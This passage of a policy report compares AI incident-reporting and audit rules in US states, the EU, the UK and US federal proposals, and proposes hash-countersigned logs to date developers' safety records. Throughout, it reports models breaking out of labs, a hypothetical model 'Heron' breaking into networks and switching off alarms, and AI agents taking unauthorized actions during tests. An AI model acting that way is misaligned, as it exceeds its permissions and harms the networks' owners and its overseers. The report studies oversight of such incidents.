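Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York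 laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with oversight by the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| What counts as an incident | The four classes above | Essentially the same | The same |
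| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| When the law takes effect | 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

A company that took nine days to report an incident, as Anthropic did with the Philadelphia police, would meet California's deadline but miss the shorter ones in New York and Illinois.

Illinois also gives companies less room to argue about when the 72-hour reporting period began. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the period when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that spent a month investigating would have to explain why it had no such belief in the first week. As in California, though, the date comes from the developer, and the report isn't required to include it.

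Each Illinois report goes to two offices, so there should be two records of when it arrived. If one office loses the report or records the wrong date, the other office's record can be used to correct the problem. An incident covered by all three states' laws would leave copies with at least four public offices. If Larkmoor gave those offices conflicting accounts, it would risk being caught only if officials compared what they had received. The California and Illinois laws let officials share incident reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but don't mention agencies in other states. Officials could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing hashes instead of the reports, provided Larkmoor had sent every office the same file.

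Large developers in Illinois must also send summaries of internal-use assessments, every three months or on another schedule. The wording seems to require the emergency agency's agreement to a different schedule, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable one. The risk summaries in Illinois transparency reports must also be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. That would make versions easier to compare automatically, but it doesn't establish when a developer wrote the summaries.

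Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists "disclosure statements" among the documents that developers must file in all three states. SB 53 contains no filing by that name, so for California the law firm may mean the internal-use summaries. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. As in California, only the Attorney General can enforce these penalties.

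Illinois's biggest addition is a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

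An auditor could ask to see the original Heron assessment and its editing history, which would reveal far more than a summary sent to a state office. But the audit happens only once a year, so Larkmoor might have many months to change a record before anyone looked. The audit also covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor would check whether Larkmoor followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but wouldn't have to check whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is in a different section.

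Developers may forbid auditors from copying or removing documents, and may restrict note-taking. An auditor could still write down the hash of each file, if the developer allowed it. The next year's auditor could then use the hashes to check whether any of the files had changed.

### What California might change

The break-ins led California to reconsider its law within a year of it taking effect. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes by November 16. The agency had to consider adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition of a critical safety incident, so that the definition would cover the recent cases. It also had to consider whether outside organizations should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether those organizations should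 work inside the developers' labs.

Newsom had recently signed two laws that could help the state find people for this work. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for the verification organizations, so the state probably won't certify any before then.

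The Governor of California's November 18 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the agency's recommendations, which go beyond checking documents. Under these recommendations, the state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The announcement doesn't mention receipts or timestamps.

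A wider incident definition would probably help most to establish dates, because it would produce reports of events that developers can now legally leave out of state filings. Independent verification would help less to show when a developer wrote a record, unless the verifier saw it at the time. An organization working inside Larkmoor's lab could see the Heron assessment on March 2 and countersign its hash that afternoon, but an auditor who arrived in December could not.

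Some incident reports might also stop going to the states. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53, and a developer could then follow that rule instead. The federal rule would not have to require developers to send anything to California. Illinois has a similar provision. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts, but if Congress passed one, a federal agency might become the only public body that knew when a report arrived.

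*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers all three states' laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. It can hold them to commitments about timing only if someone can check the dates.

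In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to verify what the companies say. They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build the expertise to assess models. They also argue that early choices, such as how officials sort incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

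Cal OES could probably make the reporting mechanism required by SB 53 more useful without a new law. The statute lists what the mechanism must include but doesn't rule out anything else, so the office could add fields for the date of discovery and the hash of the full assessment, and have the portal return a signed receipt. It is less clear that the state could penalize a developer for leaving the extra fields blank.

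## What does the EU AI Office receive from developers, and when?

The EU AI Office receives much more than the offices in the three US states. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends the office a full safety framework, an unredacted report on each of its most advanced models, updates to both, and reports of serious incidents. The office can use these documents to show what a developer had written by a given day. It relies on the developer for most earlier dates, such as when staff finished a test or first heard of an incident.

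### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers must notify the European Commission of these models, evaluate them, reduce their risks and protect them from cyberattacks. Article 55, as reproduced in the European Union's *General-purpose AI models*, also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

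The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, that threshold is under review. It is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so some Claude models below California's threshold could be above the EU's. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties remain if the Commission disagrees.

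The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. The Commission and the EU's member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they are complying. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, says they do not get this presumption. Article 55 supports the institute's reading, because it lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but mentions a presumption only for formal European standards. The Commission has said that its supervision of signatories will concentrate on whether they follow the Code.

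### From notification to release

The deadlines below come from the Act and the final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code. "Approval" means sign-off under the developer's own procedures.

| Document | When it is due | Permitted delay | Date that rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it | None stated | When the developer knew |
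| Safety framework | Within five business days of approval | None stated | When managers approved it |
| Model Report | By release in the EU | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report | When staff ran the tests and decided to release |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approval | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report | When the developer learned that an update was needed |
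| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | In exceptional circumstances | When the developer learned this |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | None stated | When the developer resolved the incident |

Suppose Larkmoor signed the Code and, on October 1, 2025, approved a plan to train Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then knew the model would pass the threshold, so it had until October 15 to notify the Commission, even though training had barely begun. The AI Office expects developers to estimate how much computing a large training run will need before they start it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

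The office knows when the notification arrived. If Larkmoor's managers had really approved the plan in August, the company was weeks late, but the notification wouldn't show that. The office could ask for Larkmoor's contract with the company that rents it computers, since that company would have its own dated copy.

Outsiders may not know that a notification exists. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one yet.

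Larkmoor must then approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notified the Commission on October 15, it had to approve the framework by November 12 and give the AI Office the unredacted text by November 19.

If somebody raised the framework's limit from 5 break-ins to 10 in March, the office could compare the new text with its November copy. According to CSET, the purpose of setting risk limits in advance is to stop a company from relaxing them to suit a release decision. Larkmoor may still revise the framework openly, and must review it at least once a year. Each update needs a version number, the date of the change and an explanation.

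The Model Report is due by March 16, 2026, when Heron goes on sale in the EU. In it, Larkmoor must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. Larkmoor must also include all test results relevant to systemic risk, so the office would have the number of break-ins. If the report gave 9 break-ins and Larkmoor later showed the hospital's lawyers a version with 3, the office's copy would show that the number had been changed.

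Larkmoor promised to assess the model before releasing it, and the report arrived on March 16, early enough to show that it did. That date doesn't prove that staff finished the assessment on March 2, because they could have written it the weekend before the release.

The permitted delay weakens this evidence. Larkmoor may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the office believes Larkmoor is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release, but it need not include the full test results. Those could arrive in early April, and the office couldn't tell from them whether Larkmoor had run the tests before or after the release. If the interim report included a hash of the results file, the office could at least confirm later that the file existed when the interim report was sent.

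The Code also provides a modest check on false content. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose Heron broke into 9 of the 40 networks, but Larkmoor reports 3 and picks five of the 40 runs at random. The samples would contradict the report only if at least four showed a break-in, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. The office can ask for a larger sample, and all 40 runs would show the true count if Larkmoor hadn't altered them.

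### Updates and incidents

After release, Larkmoor must update the Model Report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this. If Larkmoor deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before it offers the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless:

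- the model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed since the last report;
- a more capable model is less than a month from release; or
- the model counts as similar in safety to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

The problem in Larkmoor's April 20 note about the alarms could require such an update. If managers approve an updated report on April 22, the office should have it by April 29. The office would then know that Larkmoor was aware of the problem by late April, but not that a tester had found it on March 10, before the release.

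But the office would still have the March 16 report, which didn't mention the alarms. If a lawsuit revealed the tester's March 10 message, Larkmoor couldn't claim it had told the office at the time.

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, which depend on the type of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
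- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The developer must report if its model led to the harm directly or indirectly, or if the developer reasonably suspects that it did. Larkmoor would therefore probably have to report the June attack on the hospital, even though criminals were directing Heron. California law probably wouldn't require a report. If Larkmoor learned on June 8 that the attackers had used Heron, its first report would be due by June 13. The deadline would be June 10 if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations and the hospital counted as critical infrastructure.

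As in California, the deadline runs from a date that comes from the developer, which doesn't have to report it. The Code's list of required information includes when the incident started and ended, but not when the developer learned that its model was involved. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 that follows the same list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The office could sometimes get the missing date from someone else. For example, if the hospital had emailed Larkmoor about Heron on June 3, it would have a copy of the email.

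A near miss can require a developer to update its Model Report, but it doesn't require a separate incident report. The update requirement makes the Code broader than SB 53, although the Code sets no fixed number of days for the update.

### What developers keep

Much of the evidence stays with the developer. A signatory must keep its incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give them to the office on request. Under the Code's separate transparency chapter, signatories are also to protect their documentation from unauthorized changes (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but they check their own compliance.

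The rule for key decisions is looser. Signatories must track the main decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the office asks. If the office asked Larkmoor in September why it had released Heron, it might get an account written that month. The office would need the original emails and minutes to find out what managers thought in March.

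### How the office receives documents

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that developers must send their filings through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for exchanging documents. The Commission's *EU SEND* page describes encryption, two-factor login, traceability and checksums, which, like hashes, show whether a file changed in transit. The page doesn't mention whether senders get a signed copy of the checksum, which they would need to prove later which version they had sent.

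The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, is the nearest thing to published rules on receipts. It requires a qualified electronic signature, the kind with the strictest requirements in EU law, on documents sent digitally. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgment. If the file doesn't open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission can't verify, it doesn't count as received, and the Commission has to tell the sender.

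For dating records, this is much better than an unsigned upload. If Larkmoor signed its September update, the signature would tie the company to that exact text. The official date might be a little late, since a report that arrived on Monday and was acknowledged on Wednesday would count as received on Wednesday. It would still be safe to say that the report existed by then. The regulation doesn't require the acknowledgment to include a hash.

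It isn't clear that these rules apply to routine filings. The regulation's first article limits it to evaluations of models and proceedings that could lead to fines, while the article on receipts refers to documents in general. The Commission could settle this by stating that Model Reports and incident reports get the same treatment. The Commission doesn't seem to have published how the office stores filings or checks them for changes. The public will rarely see the filings, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover them and the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

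### What the office can demand, and since when

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the office has held them since 2025. If these discussions don't work, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

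A developer has more reason to be truthful about dates when it answers a formal request for documents, because the Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If Larkmoor answered with an assessment that it had written in June and dated March 2, the Commission could fine it even if Heron turned out to be safe. It is less clear that the Commission could fine Larkmoor on this ground for a false date in a Model Report, which Larkmoor sends without a request.

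An evaluation is more useful for detecting false content in a record than a false date. The Commission can ask for the same access as a developer's employees, including to the weights and source code. Its experts could repeat the break-in test on Heron. If they got 9 out of 40, they would have reason to doubt Larkmoor's reported 3, though a difference in testing methods could also explain the gap.

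The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. A case could therefore outlast the developer's duty to keep its incident records, which would make the office's own copies more important.

The duties have applied to models released on or after August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Heron came out in March 2026, so Larkmoor had to make its filings from the start, but the Commission couldn't have fined it before August 2.

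The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that changed the AI Act in 2026, delayed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use, but did not change this timetable. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on August 2. The office also has a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers, through which it could receive a dated account that hasn't gone through the company's management.

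### Developers that haven't signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the filings described here, so xAI is in the same position as the other signatories for dating safety records. Meta has not signed.

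Meta still has to obey the Act. If it releases a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must notify the Commission, report serious incidents and provide documentation on request. The Commission also says in its guidelines that it expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply, but the guidelines aren't legally binding.

The office would get fewer useful dates from Meta than from a signatory. Meta hasn't promised to deliver a Model Report by the day of release or to update it every six months, and its incident reports are due "without undue delay" instead of within a set number of days. The office could ask for the missing documents, but it would learn only that they existed by the time Meta answered.

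### How the office used its powers in 2026

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Commission didn't publish the full list of recipients.

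In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the summer's break-ins to requests that the office had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. These may be the August requests or later ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that the office acted after finding that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Since the Code is itself voluntary, those documents could be public statements, incident reports or both. None of these accounts mentions a compulsory evaluation or a fine.

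Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Huxiu sets out the case that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. On the other side, the Act requires notification before training ends, so it clearly applies to some models before release. Signatories to the Code also accept that they should assess risks during development.

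Whether the Code's incident rules apply to unreleased models will decide whether the office gets a dated report soon after the next time a model breaks out of a lab. If they do, a developer has five days to report a serious cyberattack after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face case on August 26, more than a month after the incident. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. Even if the rules apply, a warning sign like that would reach the office only if the developer chose to include it or the office asked.

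## Could the UK AI Security Institute or the US CAISI act as a witness without a legal mandate?

Either body could probably start countersigning log heads without a new law, since a witness signs only what developers choose to send it. But neither could force a developer to join or to stay. Several US proposals would give federal agencies more power over developers, though most concern incident reporting or access to models.

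### What kind of bodies are they?

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power over developers. The UK government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would not be a regulator, declare any AI system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

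The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that its remit was serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that its work was rooted in partnerships with AI companies. The statement announced no new powers.

These limits would make it hard for the institute to endorse a record, but they allow countersigning, which expresses no view of the content. The 2023 paper suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" for information from developers.

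CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, designated it as the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI. Congress has not given it a statute of its own. A draft bill from June 2026 would "formally" establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Until such a bill passes, a Commerce Secretary could presumably redirect or close CAISI without asking Congress.

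### What do the agreements cover?

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after a model's release, joint research and work in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

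CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

All of this concerns access to models. Whether CAISI also gets developers' internal safety records is unknown. NIST says the agreements support "information-sharing", which could include risk assessments and incident notes or little more than CAISI telling a developer what its tests found. The announcement doesn't mention release decisions or a duty to keep or hand over documents.

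The UK institute may see somewhat more. It reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and says it supports their safety-related decisions. If that includes advising on releases, its staff may well see the documents behind them, but the institute's public description doesn't mention keeping dated copies.

Both bodies should already know some useful dates, such as when a developer gave them access to a model, when they tested it and when they reported a problem. The UK institute's red team simulates attacks on AI systems. Its leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the team shares what it finds, and that the companies try to fix it and "report something back to us".

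Suppose the tester who discovered on March 10 that Heron could switch off a network's alarms had worked for the institute and emailed Larkmoor that afternoon. Larkmoor could still have waited until April 20 to write its own note, but even without a countersignature, it couldn't have claimed to have learned of the problem in April. This works only for problems the institute finds, and a developer's own staff run many tests that no outsider sees.

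### What would have to be added?

The simplest addition is a published policy that either body will countersign log heads from any developer whose log meets a technical standard. IPng Networks offers its witnesses as a courtesy, with no legal mandate, and a government institute could do something similar. The policy would also be open to developers that have no testing agreement. But it would bind only the public body, and only loosely, because officials could withdraw it.

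A contract clause would bind the developer as well. CAISI has just shown that it can renegotiate its agreements, and British ministers can generally make agreements without a specific Act of Parliament. A clause for Larkmoor might provide that:

- Larkmoor sends its log head every Friday, even if it has added nothing;
- the witness replies within one working day, without asking to see any records;
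- the witness publishes every head it signs and every week that Larkmoor misses;
- Larkmoor gives 30 days' notice before leaving and sends a final head on its last day.

The third item matters most to outsiders. If the clause were confidential, the hospital's lawyers wouldn't know whether Larkmoor had promised weekly heads, so they couldn't tell whether a month without any heads was a breach. The clause could also require Larkmoor to show an auditor the file behind any hash. If Larkmoor refused, the public body would have to decide whether to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for testing.

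The cryptography works without a statute, but one would be necessary to make every developer take part, penalize missed weeks and give officials a reliable right to open the files. A statute could also protect the service from a minister who lost interest in it.

### What happens when a developer withdraws?

Suppose Larkmoor sends a head every Friday until May 1 and then stops. Its existing countersignatures stay valid, so Larkmoor can't alter the April 20 note about the alarms without contradicting the May 1 head. But it could rewrite the June note about the hospital, because no countersigned head covers that note.

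The witness couldn't punish Larkmoor for leaving, but it could publish the last head and the date Larkmoor withdrew. The lawyers could then ask why Larkmoor had stopped a month before the attack. If Larkmoor came back in September, the witness would resume from the May 1 head, and Larkmoor would have to prove that everything up to then was unchanged. Anything it had added over the summer would get only a September date.

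A disagreement about testing could also end the countersigning if one agreement covered both. Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in 2026. A developer that withholds a model could still send log heads, since a hash reveals nothing about the model, but it might not bother if ending the testing had ended the whole agreement. Keeping the witness service in a separate policy or contract would therefore be safer.

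Governments can interrupt these relationships as well. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Read literally, the order covered British officials. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning and didn't regain it until July 1, according to the University of Surrey.

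A week later, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A witness would be less exposed to this risk than a tester, because an order restricting access to a model wouldn't normally cover a 32-byte hash of a document. A government that wanted to stop the exchange could still write a broader order.

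### Are they suited to the job?

The institutes' skill in testing AI models is not a strong reason to use them as witnesses, because checking a consistency proof doesn't require it. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, who know how to test whether a model can break into a network. That knowledge would be more useful for deciding which records developers should log, or for reading the records if a dispute arose.

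A better argument is that the institutes already have channels to developers. Larkmoor's safety staff would already know whom to contact, and the lawyers on both sides would have an agreement to build on. A new agency might need a year to reach the same point. CAISI is also part of NIST, which keeps official US time and could supply a reliable clock.

Developers may also prefer a witness that can't fine them. That preference would matter a great deal if they had to send full incident notes, but much less if they sent only hashes, which give an official nothing to act on. It isn't clear how separate the institutes are from officials who can punish developers. CAISI can't punish anyone, but Lutnick, who heads its parent department, signed the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

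However, neither body can compel a developer to join. A company that expected to rewrite its records would have good reason to stay away, so the service might mostly confirm the dates of records from companies that were already careful. Publishing a list of participants would help a little, because customers and journalists could ask other companies why they weren't on it.

A research mission also fits awkwardly with a service that people may rely on for ten years or more. The UK institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", which is a sensible way to keep up with new models. But a witness has to do the same routine task every week, and someone has to be responsible for it after the researchers who set it up have moved on. Neither body is very old, yet the UK institute has already been renamed and CAISI has had to renegotiate its agreements.

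An institute's dependence on a developer's goodwill is harder to fix. If CAISI wants early access to Larkmoor's next model, its staff may hesitate to announce that Larkmoor missed two Friday deadlines. Software could publish each head and each gap automatically, so nobody would have to decide whether to embarrass the company. That would deal with missed weeks, but it wouldn't stop a company from threatening to leave unless CAISI changed the rules.

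The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in London, made a broader version of this criticism on July 13, 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group found that the UK AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm.

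Such a regulator could do far more about a dangerous model than any witness. But its power to compel access to models wouldn't automatically extend to records. It could retest Heron and still not know what information Larkmoor's managers had in March. Parliament would have to add a power to demand documents, and preferably a duty to log them as they were written. A regulator that could set conditions for release might be able to make countersigning one of them.

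The UK government has not committed to anything of the kind. In August, after AI agents took unauthorized actions during the institute's tests, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law requiring tests before release would give the institute more dates for models, but it would help with safety records only if it covered them.

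### What could change in Washington?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is in force. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order assigns the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models qualify. The agencies designing the framework must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't name CAISI.

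The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Agencies could still ask developers to send log heads as part of the framework, but the order gives them no power to require them.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained on the day of the order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In September, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to let the NSA evaluate their most powerful models before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The evaluations would look at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would learn what a model could do before its release, but not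 necessarily what the developer had written about it.

OpenAI's June proposal would give the testing to CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Countersigning would not have this capacity problem, because a server can sign a log head in well under a second, however many models come out.

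Other proposals would produce documents with an official date of arrival:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require large developers to register with an Under Secretary of Commerce and undergo a yearly audit. The audit report would also go to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who opted in (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.
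- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants confidential disclosures to the federal government every three months about how far developers have automated their own research. Developers would report material changes within four business days, under the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The group was still promoting the idea in October, when DiMolfetta (2026) covered it in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.
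- A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have developers send product information to the Department of Energy before deployment (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It is unclear whether the framework would have any agency receive developers' records.

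Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for increasingly strict rules over the year. In June, he called for mandatory testing that went beyond the executive order (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed placing evaluators inside the labs and giving the government power to block risky training. These evaluators, like the in-lab verifiers California has considered, could get a new record countersigned the same day.

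The White House has meanwhile chosen a voluntary route. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3, the companies and the leaders of the White House's AI task force agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

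Those control standards may be the quickest way to introduce countersigning in the United States. Without a vote in Congress, the companies could agree in January to log their safety records and send the log heads to CAISI each week. The accord is nonbinding, so a company could also drop the practice quickly.

| Proposal | Who would receive what | Could a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies: access to the most capable models | Yes |
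| American AI Security Act | NSA: access to models before release | No, if enacted |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce: incident reports | No, if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce: registrations and audit reports | No, if enacted |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy: product information | No, if enacted |
| Senate Democratic framework | Unclear | Unclear |
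| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal government: quarterly disclosures | No, if enacted |
| Amodei's November plan | Evaluators inside labs: access to the developer's work | No, if enacted |
| Joint Commitment | Auditors hired by the companies: access for audits | Yes |

### The House bill that asks for the date of discovery

The AI Incident Reporting Act would do the most to fill the gap in the California and EU rules, which don't require developers to state when they discovered an incident. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, and would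 require the report to include the date of discovery or the approximate period.

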